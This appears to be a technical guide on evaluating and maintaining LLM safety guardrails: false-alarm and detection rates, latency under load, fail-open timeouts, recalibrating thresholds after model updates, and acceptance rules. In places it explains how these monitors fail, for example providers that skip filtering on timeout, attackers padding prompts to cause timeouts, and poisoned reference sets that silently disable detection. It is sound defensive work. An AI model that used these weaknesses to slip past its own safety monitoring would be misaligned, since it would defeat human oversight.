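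Labelling takes the most work, but when harmful requests are rare, the FPR can be estimated by labelling only a sample of the flagged requests. Suppose the guardrail flags 1,200 of 100,000 randomly drawn live requests, and reviewers find that 240 of a random 300 flagged requests are benign. Then about 80% of the flags, or 960, are false alarms. If harmful requests are rare, close to 100,000 of the requests are benign, so the FPR is about 0.96%. Labelling only 300 of the flagged requests is alone enough to make this estimate uncertain by about 0.05 percentage points either way.

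The reviewers need to know the subject. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short attack requests and the harmless requests that resembled them, because a request to find a flaw and repair it can look much like a request to exploit it.

### Privacy, and harmful requests in the logs

People may tell a chatbot about their health, their finances or their employer's secrets, so a team may not be free to store or read users' messages. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the Gemini traffic they used. Sharma and colleagues collected benign training data from outside contractors instead of from production, but they used samples of live traffic to measure refusals and estimate the cost of running the classifiers.

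Removing personal details changes the text and may change the score. The team can check this by scoring some requests before and after the removal inside the production system and keeping only the two scores. A stricter approach is to store no text, only the score, length, language and type of customer. This is enough to count flags by group, but nobody can label those requests later or run them through the next version of the model, so every new version has to score fresh traffic.

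Some customers, such as hospitals or security firms, may forbid any storage of their requests, and their requests may be the most unusual. Stored samples will not include their traffic. The team can still count how many of their requests the guardrail flags, or give them a way to test it on their own prompts.

Live logs also contain harmful requests that nobody has labelled. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, the share of all requests that the guardrail flags is

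$$F = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}.$$

Setting T so that F is 1% therefore makes T too high, as mislabelled prompts in a stored benign set also do. In the example with two bell curves, if 0.5% of the requests in the log are harmful, T is 2.48 instead of 2.33. The FPR is then 0.65%, and the TPR falls from 75% to 70%. If 1% of the requests are harmful, the FPR is 0.37% and the TPR is 63%.

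A second guard model used to clean the log will tend to remove harmless requests that look dangerous. Those requests cause false alarms, so the measured FPR will be too low without them. The public WildChat collection has the same weakness because its benign labels come from automatic classification. The hand check of top-scoring prompts recommended earlier is safer, and it should include requests just below T if the team may lower T.

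Missed attacks are harder to find, because they are among the vast number of requests that the guardrail passed, and a random sample of those will contain very few. *Clio* (2024) describes a more targeted search using Anthropic's privacy-preserving system for studying real conversations. The system groups conversations into clusters, and the researchers looked for clusters with worrying content that the safety classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. The search gives no TPR, because nobody labelled every conversation, but a team can use it to choose which kinds of request to add to its labelled harmful prompts.

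## Measuring the guardrail inside the running service

Rerunning stored prompts and sampling live traffic both test whether a guardrail gives the right verdict. A running service must also return the verdict in time, and a time limit can force a team to change the cutoff. Chen tested the COGNIT-Guard cascade both offline and as a live service. The cascade puts a small classifier on an ordinary processor (CPU) in front of a larger model on a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. The offline test favoured a cutoff of θ = 0.80, but the live service used 0.70.

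### A cutoff chosen under a time limit

The small classifier's verdict stands if its confidence reaches θ, and the larger model decides the rest. Every request takes up CPU time. An escalated request also takes time to reach the accelerator (T_dispatch) and to run there (T_acc). If e(θ) is the share of requests with confidence below θ, the average response time is

$$\mathrm{E}[T] = T_{\text{CPU}} + e(\theta)\,\big(T_{\text{dispatch}} + T_{\text{acc}}\big).$$

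A higher θ sends more requests to the better model and makes the guardrail slower. If slower hardware forces the team to lower θ, the guardrail's error rates change even when both models give the same scores as before.

Chen's offline test used 635 stored prompts, of which 238 were benign:

| θ | Escalated | FPR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 2.52% | 97.17% | 10.50 ms |
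| 0.70 | 8.3% | 2.52% | 97.32% | 11.47 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 98.58% | 14.27 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0% | 98.58% | 17.40 ms |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.42% | 98.90% | 21.76 ms |

A cutoff of 0.80 removed all the false alarms and took less time than 0.90, with the same accuracy. The live test used 130 prompts at θ = 0.70. The guardrail escalated 5.4% of them, classified 129 correctly and raised no false alarms, but took 41.63 ms on average.

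### Where the time went

| Stage | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on the CPU | 10.50 ms | 38.91 ms |
| Sending a request to the accelerator | not counted | 28.80 ms |
| Larger model on the accelerator | 21.76 ms | 21.77 ms |

The accelerator was as fast as expected. The CPU stage took almost four times as long as in the offline test because that test had used features computed in advance, while the live service first had to split each text into words and compare it with a stored collection. A diagnostic mode, which also retrieves similar training examples for a human reviewer, took 85.36 ms. Input length also affected processing time, as the live mode took only 22.79 ms on a benchmark with shorter texts.

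Sending a request to the accelerator took longer than running the model on it. Copying the data took only 0.82 ms, and the rest of the sending time was mostly communication between programs on the same machine.

With the live figures, the average time per request is 38.91 + 50.57e milliseconds, where e is the fraction of requests escalated. Chen reports no live run at θ = 0.80, but if that cutoff escalated 33.7% of requests, as it did offline, the average would be about 56 ms. Chen says the limit for such guardrails is typically under 50 ms, so the cascade could escalate only about 22% of requests. Sending every request straight to the accelerator would take about 51 ms per request, so at θ = 0.80 the live cascade would probably be slower than the same system without its small classifier.

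The offline averages also seem too low by Chen's formula. At θ = 0.80, a third of the requests should have taken about 32 ms, the sum of both stages, yet the 95th percentile was 21.83 ms. The offline measurements apparently included only the accelerator time for escalated requests. Adding the CPU time would raise the average from 14.27 ms to about 17.8 ms.

### How much the live test shows about errors

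Offline, a threshold of θ = 0.70 gave six false alarms among 238 benign prompts (2.52%). The live test gave none among 48, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 7.4%. If the true rate were still 2.52%, a test of 48 prompts would show no false alarms about 29% of the time. The small classifier alone would have flagged one of the 48, so the live evidence that escalation prevents false alarms comes from a single prompt.

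The offline comparison between cutoffs is more informative because it used the same prompts for each cutoff. Six benign prompts triggered false alarms at 0.70 and none did at 0.80 (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.03). However, 0.80 was the best of several cutoffs tried on those prompts, so its advantage may be partly luck.

The two cutoffs also came from different data, so they could differ even on identical machines. Chen found 0.80 in the test on the 635 prompts, chose 0.70 on a separate validation set, and drew the live prompts from a third set. The small classifier may also have behaved differently, since it flagged six of the 238 benign prompts with cached features but 14 in the full diagnostic mode. Chen's measurements show that the live service was much slower, but they don't show that the hardware was the reason for the lower cutoff.

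A team can separate these causes by sending every labelled prompt through both models in the live service, whatever the first model's confidence, and logging that confidence, both verdicts and the time of each stage. From this log it can calculate the escalation share, FPR, TPR and average time for every θ, then compare them with results for the same prompts on the development machine. At Chen's live speeds, 635 prompts would take about a minute. The team should still choose θ on one part of the prompts and measure the error rates on another.

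### Slow requests behind a fast average

Chen's time limit applies to the average, but the 95th percentile of the live times was 76.25 ms. At least a tenth of the requests took more than 50 ms. These were all the escalated requests, which averaged 89.48 ms, and the slowest 5% of the requests that were settled on the CPU.

Response times in a cascade fall into two groups, so a small change in the escalation share can greatly change a high percentile. If Chen's live service escalated 10% of requests instead of 5.4%, the average would rise by about 2 ms, but the 95th percentile would rise to about 88 ms, the median for escalated requests.

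Cascades built for other purposes show the same pattern. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that a cascade for grading students' work, run with OpenAI's GPT models, cut the median time by 64% compared with always using the large model, but cut the 95th-percentile time by only 6%.

Slow requests can hold up the whole service. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested a guard that checks whether web users may see the data they ask for. The guard settles most requests with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. In a test with 300 concurrent requests, 10% went to the language model. The median time was 27.7 ms, and the 95th percentile was nearly two seconds. The system handled 42 requests per second, compared with 232 without the guard.

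### Queues and cold starts

Chen sent the live requests one at a time, so none had to wait for another. Real requests arrive at irregular intervals and form queues. For a single worker and random arrivals at rate λ, the average wait is given by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{E}[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \lambda\,\mathrm{E}[S],$$

where S is the time needed to process a request and ρ is the share of time the worker is busy. Suppose one worker runs the CPU stage and always takes 38.91 ms:

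| Requests per second | Worker busy | Average wait | Average total for the CPU stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 12 ms | 51 ms |
| 15 | 58% | 27 ms | 66 ms |
| 20 | 78% | 68 ms | 107 ms |
| 24 | 93% | 275 ms | 314 ms |

Ten requests per second push the average above 50 ms, even though the worker is idle most of the time and the accelerator hasn't been used. Extra workers would shorten the waits considerably, so the test needs the same number of workers as the real service.

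In a test of a guardrail at Uber, heavier load mainly slowed the slowest requests. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check users' requests and the answers of customer-facing AI agents. They tested it on one accelerator at 5 to 50 requests per second. The 90th-percentile latency stayed between 57 and 61 ms, within their objective of 100 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms and crossed 100 ms at 30 requests per second, although the accelerator was never more than 65% busy. A team whose objective applied to the 99th percentile would therefore need more capacity at that rate. These times exclude the network and the surrounding application, and in Chen's service, communication outside the model took longer than the model itself.

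To keep response times predictable, Pal and colleagues reject prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the accelerator. These make up 2.1% of production traffic. If an application treats a rejection as a block and most of these prompts are benign, the length limit blocks more benign requests than a threshold with a 1% FPR. A test that counts only the model's verdicts would miss these blocks.

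Workers are also slower just after they start. On Chen's accelerator, the larger model averaged 48.20 ms from a cold start and 21.77 ms once it was warm and its weights stayed in the accelerator's memory. The live test began after 20 warm-up runs, so it left out the slow start. About 93% of the tokens in Uber's guardrail prompts are the same instructions each time, so the software caches its work on them and reuses it. The first request on a new worker has to process the whole prompt, about 14 times as many tokens as usual. New workers often start when traffic rises, just as the existing ones are becoming overloaded.

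### Running the load test

The way a load-testing tool sends requests can hide the slowdown it is meant to detect. In a closed-loop test, as *LLMRunner* (2026) defines it, each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next request. When the guardrail slows down, the users send fewer requests, which reduces its load. An open-loop test sends requests at a set rate without waiting for replies. It is usually the better choice for a public service, where new users keep arriving during a slowdown.

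Even a tool set to a fixed rate can stop sending when the service stalls, so it never records the requests that would have waited. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this coordinated omission and recommends timing each request from when it was *due* to be sent. Suppose the plan is 100 requests per second and the guardrail freezes for ten seconds. A tool that pauses may record a single ten-second request, although about 1,000 requests would have arrived during the freeze and waited five seconds on average.

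The load-testing tool can also be too slow. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) ran load-testing tools against a simulated server that added almost no delay. When set to 1,000 requests per second, two common single-process tools reached only 146 and 443. Single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds to the measured times, while the researchers' multi-process tool added 0.63 ms. A team can run the same check on its tool before attributing a delay to the guardrail.

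A load test for a guardrail can then go through these steps:

1. Run the complete service, with the main model, the network calls and the planned number of workers, and time each stage separately.
2. Send labelled benign and harmful prompts with the same mix of lengths as live traffic. Don't repeat a few prompts over and over, because the cache would make the service look faster than it is.
3. Start with cold workers and report the warm-up period separately.
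4. Raise the arrival rate in steps until the service can't keep up, and continue a little beyond that point. Repeat the test with a sudden jump to the same rate, then lower the load and check that the service recovers without help.
5. At each rate, record the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the share of requests escalated and the share with no verdict by the deadline. Record the scores, FPR and TPR as well, since larger batches can change the scores slightly.
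6. Make the guardrail fail in several ways. Shut it down, make it return errors, and make it accept requests without ever answering.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, recommends testing both gradual and sudden increases in load because caches can make the results differ. It also recommends testing what happens when a service never responds, because callers can run out of resources while they wait. The test at each request rate has to run long enough to measure rare slow requests. With 1,000 requests, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, so the measured 99th-percentile latency can vary a lot between runs.

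### When no verdict arrives in time

If the deadline passes without a verdict, the service must either let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Providers differ on this, and a customer may not notice which choice their provider made.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter for the Azure OpenAI service that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering and returns the status code 200, which normally means success. The only sign is an error object where the filter's results usually appear, and Microsoft advises customers to check for it. An application that checks only the status code will treat the unfiltered answer as filtered. An application can fail closed instead by withholding every answer that carries the error.

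Google's screening service, Model Armor, also fails open when customers use it through the company's agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. But the request fails if the customer's screening template doesn't exist in the region that handles the request.

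At the internet company Cloudflare, the customer's settings determine what happens when the guard model doesn't respond. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* says the request is blocked if at least one category of harm is set to "block". A preview version of the page adds that if a category is set to "flag", the request proceeds without evaluation. A customer who changes a category from "flag" to "block" may also change what happens during an outage.

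Teams that build their own guardrails may never have deliberately chosen whether those guardrails fail open or closed. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, the behavior often depends on how a programmer wrote the error handling. Code that logs the error and continues fails open, and code that turns every error into a refusal fails closed. The post recommends counting each bypass caused by a timeout and sending an alert when there are too many.

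Missing verdicts change the guardrail's real error rates. Let u be the share of benign requests with no verdict in time, and v the same share for harmful requests. If FPR and TPR are the rates among requests that do get a verdict, then

$$\text{benign requests refused (fail closed)} = (1-u)\,\mathrm{FPR} + u,$$

$$\text{harmful requests caught (fail open)} = (1-v)\,\mathrm{TPR}.$$

Failing closed on 0.5% of benign requests raises an FPR of 1% to about 1.5%. Failing open on 0.5% of harmful requests lowers a TPR of 75% only to 74.6%. But harmful requests may time out more often than benign ones, for example if attackers pad them with long text to slow the guardrail down. If 20% of them time out, detection falls to 60%. The load test should therefore include labelled harmful prompts and report their timeouts separately.

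The response to a late safety check can depend on the action's risk. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions and creating an urgent case for review. Lower-risk actions may go ahead, but only if the system logs and escalates them. Repeated timeouts switch the deployment to a restricted mode, so that one slow component doesn't hold up everything else.

A cascade can also fall back on its first stage when the second times out, because the first stage's result is usually available by then. In Chen's service, a 70 ms deadline would cut off nearly all the escalated requests, which are those where the small classifier had the lowest confidence. The service could use the small classifier's verdict on these requests instead of passing or refusing them all. This is the same as setting θ to 0.50, which gave an FPR of 2.52% and an accuracy of 97.17% offline. The team can measure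 this fallback in advance like any other operating point.

Using the first stage's verdict when the second stage is down is less suitable for a cascade whose first stage flags many harmless requests on purpose. With this fallback, Anthropic's earlier cascade could refuse about 10% of traffic while its second stage was down.

### Setting the deadline

A short deadline produces many missing verdicts, while a long one can let a guardrail fault take down the whole product. In an example from Google, servers that can hold 1,000 requests at once receive 1,000 requests per second, each normally taking 100 ms. If 5% of requests never finish and the deadline is 100 seconds, the servers would need to hold 5,000 stuck requests at once, so about 80% of all requests fail. With a one-second deadline, they would need to hold only about 145 requests, including the normal ones.

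The deadline has to cover the whole chain of calls. If a request has a 150 ms limit and has already waited 120 ms for the small classifier, a call to Chen's accelerator, which takes about 51 ms, would almost certainly finish too late, so the service should skip it and apply its failure policy immediately. Automatic retries also need a limit, because they add load to a guardrail that is already overloaded. In another of Google's examples, three layers of software each retry a failed call three times, so one user action produces 64 attempts on the database below them.

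A service can also act before requests start to time out. *Compass* (2026) sets a limit L for the 95th percentile of response times and subtracts the 95th percentile of the processing time, s₉₅. The remainder is the time a request can afford to wait. Dividing it by the average processing time s̄ gives the number of requests that can safely be ahead in the queue:

$$N = \frac{L - s_{95}}{\bar s}.$$

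If Chen's live cascade processed one request at a time under a 150 ms limit, N would be (150 − 76.25)/41.63, or about 1.8, so a new request could wait behind one other but not two. When the queue grows beyond N, *Compass* switches to a faster configuration, then returns to the more accurate one when the load falls.

In a guardrail, the faster configuration might use a lower θ. The FPR would then depend on how busy the service is, and a test during a quiet period would measure only the slower, more accurate configuration. The team therefore needs the FPR and TPR of each configuration, and a log of which configuration handled each request.

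## Re-setting a threshold that has moved

When a test finds the wrong FPR, the cause may be a fault, such as a mismatched chat template or a bad server. The team should fix the fault rather than adjust the threshold, because a threshold set to suit the fault will be wrong once the fault is repaired. If there is no fault and the updated system simply produces different scores, the team has to change the guardrail, with options ranging from choosing a new T to retraining the classifier on labelled prompts. Shire and Kim compared most of these options on the nine first-phase cases of their study of model updates, eight of which had at least doubled the FPR.

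### A new threshold from stored benign prompts

The fix that takes the least work is to repeat the original procedure. The team runs its stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets a new T from the new scores, leaving the classifier as it is. This requires one pass over about 1,000 prompts and no new labels. It also requires the text of the prompts, so a team that kept only the old scores can't do it.

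In Shire and Kim's nine cases, the average FPR after this repair was between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With other benign prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. The repair also worked for their neural-network probe, whose FPR ended within a factor of two of the target in all nine cases.

Those figures are averages over many reshuffles of the prompts, but a team re-sets its threshold only once. The larger samples and the order-statistic rule described earlier are therefore just as useful the second time, and the team again needs fresh benign prompts to measure the result.

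If an update only shifts or stretches the scores, the new T flags exactly the same prompts that the old T flagged on the old model. Re-setting the threshold requires only scores, so it works for guard models and hosted moderation services as well as probes. A guardrail with two cutoffs needs a new value for each.

The prompts have to come from the population on which the old T was validated. *The base case*, the anonymous paper on training stages mentioned earlier, re-set T by matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs, which restored the target rate only when the inputs came from that population. For example, if the old T was flagging 3% of benign live requests instead of the target 1%, matching it on live requests reproduces the 3%.

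None of the nine cases involved under-flagging. The same procedure should lower a T that has become too high, but Shire and Kim do not report such a repair for the one real update that caused under-flagging.

### Why detection may not recover

The new T depends only on benign scores, so it doesn't guarantee any particular TPR. In the earlier example, an update raised the benign mean from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, which took the FPR at the old T to 5.4%. The new T for a 1% target is 0.4 + 1.2 × 2.326 = 3.19. If the harmful scores moved in the same way, the TPR returns to its old value of 75%. If they kept their mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1, the TPR is only 42%, although AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.952.

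Shire and Kim saw a milder version of this when Mistral's chat model replaced its base model. They measured the TPR on two sets of labelled prompts:

| TPR | Old model, old T | New model, old T | New model, new T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

The high TPR in the middle column came with an FPR many times its target. Re-setting T removed both the false alarms and the extra detections, and left the guardrail slightly worse than before the update. In the other seven cases, the TPR stayed close to its old value or rose.

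A team should therefore compare the TPR at the new T with the TPR before the update, using the same labelled harmful prompts. If the TPR has dropped a lot, moving T again can recover detections only by adding false alarms. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case, which they call ranking collapse, when they moved probes between benchmarks.

### Matching the old rank in live traffic

A team without a usable benign set may still have unlabelled live requests. It can measure the share that scored T or higher before the update, then choose a new T that flags the same share afterwards. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer and tested it on pools of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful. The FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target when the harmful share was the same before and after the update.

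When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% in the first pool to 5% in the second, the FPR fell to 12–31% of its target and the TPR fell to 20.5–32.0%. When 25% of the prompts in the second pool were harmful, the TPR was at most 6.6%.

The example with two bell curves shows why. With 1% harmful traffic, the old T flags 1.74% of all requests, made up of 0.99% false alarms and 0.75% detections. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the model doesn't change, keeping the flagged share at 1.74% raises T from 2.33 to 3.41, which cuts the FPR to 0.03% and the TPR from 75% to 34%. The guardrail becomes weaker just as harmful requests become more common. If the harmful share instead falls to 0.1%, the FPR rises to 1.7%.

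A safer version scores the same logged requests with both models, so the harmful share can't change between the two measurements. A small error remains if the update changes the TPR. With 1% harmful traffic, each 10-percentage-point fall in the TPR adds about 0.1 percentage points to the FPR.

*Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim discuss, shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can give calibrated probabilities after every possible update. The paper studies probes that predict a vision-language model's errors.

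### Re-estimating means and spreads

Shire and Kim's probe standardises each activation by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation. A model update can make both values out of date. This repair re-estimates them on the new model and keeps the probe's weights and T.

The result depends on the mix of prompts used for the new estimates. With the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 1% harmful, it was about 5 to 10 times the target in the seven Aegis cases and more than 20 times in the two WildGuardMix cases. Using only benign prompts had a similar effect, and both of these choices were worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases.

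The problem is that the original means sat halfway between benign and harmful prompts. In a one-dimensional version of the example, an equal mix of the two classes has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80, so a T of 2.326 is 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. Benign prompts alone have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold 0.46 standard deviations above their mean flags 32% of them.

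The method therefore needs a balanced set of labelled prompts, and even then it ended up further from the target than simply re-setting T did. It did help Shire and Kim understand the cause of the damage, since re-estimating only the means gave about three quarters of the improvement across the seven Aegis cases.

A related shortcut moves T to keep it the same number of standard deviations from the mean score. It failed on a different kind of detector, which scores prompts by their similarity to stored examples. With Qwen2.5 as the backbone, the TPR fell to 0.3% or less across a wide range of layers, while with Mistral the FPR was 3 to 55 times its target. A team that has the individual benign scores has no reason to use this shortcut, because it can set the new T directly from those scores.

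### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Realignment tries to make the new model's activations look like the old model's, so that the old probe can read them. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map A that takes each new activation h to an estimate of the old one. The probe then scores Ah instead of h. A linear probe with weights w needs no extra computation for this, because

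$$w^\top (A h) = (A^\top w)^\top h,$$

so the team can build the map into the weights. It needs access to the old model, or to activations saved from it, and a separate map for each layer and update.

The two studies of this repair seem to contradict each other. Duan tried it on 216 cases. In 111 of them, AUROC had fallen enough to need a repair, and the repair succeeded in all 111. For probes that detect personal data, AUROC was 0.855 before the updates, fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair. Maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts made the probes much worse, which suggests the correct maps recovered a real correspondence between the models.

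Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map because Duan doesn't specify a fitting method. Ridge regression finds the linear map that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They kept the old T and tested both maps on 27 cases, nine each from the first phase, the second phase and their own fine-tunes.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
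|---|---|---|
| State before repair | AUROC had clearly fallen | AUROC had hardly changed |
| Success means | Half the lost AUROC recovered, or AUROC above 0.70 | FPR at the old T within a factor of 1.5 of target |
| Successful repairs | 111 of 111 | Ridge 0 of 27, Procrustes 14 of 27 |

These results are compatible because a map can put harmful prompts back above benign ones and still leave every score half a standard deviation too high, which would more than triple a 1% FPR. In Shire and Kim's second phase, six of the nine updates had left the FPR within a factor of 1.5 of its old value, but after the ridge map was applied, none of the nine had an FPR within a factor of 1.5 of the target. Applying the map can evidently make a threshold that still works miss its target FPR.

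Duan's criterion is also lenient. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.68 and recovered to 0.71 would count as repaired, although it would still be far worse than before. *Fighting the drift*, another anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim discuss, compared realigned probes with ones retrained on each new version of the model. Realignment closed much of the gap, but in some cases the realigned probe still did worse than the retrained one, or worse than a probe with no repair.

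Realignment is therefore a way to repair lost ranking, and a team that uses it should set a new T on the mapped scores of benign prompts. Shire and Kim kept the old T in their test, so it doesn't show how well realignment works with a new T.

### Retraining, and probes that carry over

The repair that takes the most work is retraining the classifier on the new model. If the labels describe the prompt ("this request is harmful"), they remain valid, and the team only has to run the old training set through the new model. If they describe the model's answers, people have to label the updated model's answers, because they differ from the old ones.

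Retraining recovered nearly all the lost AUROC in Duan's test, but it helps little when AUROC hasn't fallen. Across 16 comparisons, Shire and Kim found that a retrained probe's AUROC was typically only 0.002 higher than the old probe's on the new model. None of the repaired probes in Duan's 216 cases needed retraining, because Duan always chose the successful repair that used the fewest resources, and realignment was enough each time.

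A retrained classifier has its own range of scores, so the old T doesn't apply to it. The team has to set T from scratch, on benign prompts that weren't in the training data.

Bakker and Louizos designed their example-based probes to transfer between models without retraining. The probes take as input the angles between a prompt's activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, which any model can process. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned, these probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), compared with 4.8 to 8.1 for ordinary probes.

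Moving a probe to an entirely different model was less reliable. On one dataset of unsafe answers, AUROC was 94.9 for probes trained on the same model and 86.4 for transferred ones. Transferred AUROC was 57.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, whose model family was not used to choose the probe, although that estimate is uncertain because few of the model's answers were unsafe. In a related test, the share of positive cases caught at a 10% FPR fell more than AUROC did. A transferred probe could save labelling work, but it still needs a new T on each model, and labelled harmful prompts are needed to show that the transfer worked.

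### A score scale with a fixed meaning

A new T also has to reach every place that uses it. One score may block requests above one threshold, alert staff above a lower one and escalate above a third, and customers may have set thresholds of their own. Berlin proposes keeping all these thresholds fixed and changing the score instead. Each release of the model ships with a conversion from its raw score to a calibrated score that always corresponds to the same FPR:

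| Calibrated score | Target FPR | FPR on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | too few benign examples |

Between these points the scale follows the logarithm of the FPR, so 0.40 corresponds to an FPR of about 0.32%. Calibrated scores never exceed 0.99, so a threshold of 1 flags nothing.

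To build the conversion, the developer scores a large benign set with the new model and sorts the scores. Each score gets an FPR according to its rank. For the k-th highest of n scores, this is

$$\frac{k-0.3175}{n+0.365},$$

which is slightly less than k/n because a threshold chosen from a sample tends to flag a slightly smaller share of fresh inputs. The correction is minor. For the 50th-highest of 50,000 scores it is about 0.6% of the FPR, while the sampling error is about 28%. The developer then interpolates between the ranks and stores the result in a file of less than 200 kilobytes.

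Suppose a customer in the earlier example blocks everything with a calibrated score of at least 0.30. The customer keeps this threshold after the update, and the FPR stays at 1%. The raw score that corresponds to 0.30 has risen from 2.33 to 3.19, and a raw score of 2.33 now converts to only 0.15.

The held-out errors in the table are small, at most 2.3% of the target FPR for targets down to 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. However, they come from the credit-card fraud test described earlier, which used one detector and one dataset. The test shows that the conversion generalises to similar data, but it doesn't show how the conversion would perform over successive versions of a language-model guardrail.

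The choice of detector also helped. Berlin used logistic regression because boosted trees, a common alternative, produced scores that bunched together at an FPR of about 0.1%, which prevented stricter thresholds. Guard models whose "unsafe" probabilities cluster near 1 would have the same problem, because no conversion can separate tied scores.

Like any re-set based on benign data, the scale holds the FPR steady only while benign traffic resembles the data used to fit it, and it doesn't measure detection. The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at an FPR of 0.1%, but a much worse detector could have had an equally accurate scale. Berlin treats detection as a separate decision, in which developers compare the TPR of candidate models at the same FPR.

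### Protecting the reference set

Every method that sets T from benign prompts relies on those prompts being benign, because mislabelled harmful ones can push T too high. In Shire and Kim's tests, when 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set was harmful, the re-set guardrail flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean set.

Such a failure wouldn't bother ordinary users, because false alarms almost disappear as well. A team therefore needs to control changes to the reference set. It can restrict write access, log and review every change, and compare the file with a protected copy before each re-set. A person should check any requests taken automatically from live traffic before they enter the set.

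The team also needs to measure the TPR at the new T on labelled harmful prompts, because this check doesn't depend on the benign set. A small number of these prompts is enough to detect a collapse. If the guardrail normally flags 70% of harmful prompts, it should flag about 35 out of 50. A guardrail damaged as in Shire and Kim's tests would flag one or none.

Shire and Kim's check for malicious updates works this way, using 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each category of harm. It finds the category with the largest fall in TPR and raises an alarm if the fall is bigger than harmless updates produce. In their stronger set of attacks, the check flagged all eight models whose TPR in the targeted category had fallen by at least ten percentage points at both the old T and the re-set one.

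The check raised no false alarms in 603 trials with harmless updates, but the researchers had set the alarm level on those same trials so that there would be none. They also designed the check after seeing the results of the attacks, and no attack tried to get around it. Its estimate of the loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the true value in only five of nine cases. The check covers only the categories it contains, and only while attackers don't know its prompts. Someone who doesn't maintain the benign set should therefore keep the prompts.

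### Choosing a repair

| What the team observed | Repair to try | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens differ between stacks, or only some machines give different scores | Fix the fault and leave T alone | Scores of the same prompts on every type of machine |
| FPR off target, with AUROC and the TPR at the target FPR nearly unchanged | New T from stored benign prompts | FPR on fresh benign prompts, and TPR at the new T |
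| FPR on target for stored prompts but not for live requests | New T from a checked sample of current benign traffic | FPR for each group of requests, and TPR |
| No stored benign prompts, only unlabelled traffic | Match the old rank, scoring the same requests with both models | FPR on a labelled sample as soon as one exists, and TPR |
| AUROC has fallen, or the TPR stays low after a new T | Realign the activations or retrain the classifier, then set a new T | AUROC, then FPR and TPR at the new T |
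| Several products or customers set thresholds on the same score | Refit a fixed score scale at each release | FPR at every threshold in use, and TPR at each |
| Detection collapses after a re-set and false alarms nearly vanish | Restore the reference set from a protected copy and set T again | TPR by category on separately held harmful prompts, and the highest-scoring "benign" prompts by hand |

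## Staged release, acceptance rules and later re-tests

Before a new or re-set threshold goes into service, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough. People who have spent weeks on a guardrail will be tempted to excuse a result just outside a limit, so the team should write down its limits, and what happens if the guardrail misses one, before it sees any results.

### Writing acceptance rules

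A complete rule gives the quantity, the limit, the test sample and the confidence level. For a guardrail with a target FPR of 1%, a set of rules might look like this, with each limit tested at one-sided 95% confidence:

| Quantity | Limit | Sample | Passes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | Below 1.5% | 6,400 benign requests | At most 79 flags |
| TPR in each category of harm | Above 60% | 200 harmful prompts per category | At least 132 flags |
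| Response time | 99% of requests within 100 ms | 10,000 requests at peak load | At most 83 slower requests |
| No verdict by the deadline | Below 0.1% | The same 10,000 requests | At most 4 missing verdicts |

The counts come from the binomial distribution. If the true FPR were 1.5%, a sample of 6,400 would produce 79 or fewer flags only about 4% of the time. A guardrail at its 1% target passes about 97% of the time. The 1.5% limit has to be higher than the target because, with a 1% limit, the same test design would fail an on-target guardrail about 95% of the time.

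These rules require evidence that the guardrail meets the limit. A rule that requires only "no significant difference from the old version" is much weaker, because a small enough sample will almost always pass it. Under the rule in the table, even a run of 100 benign prompts with no flags would fail.

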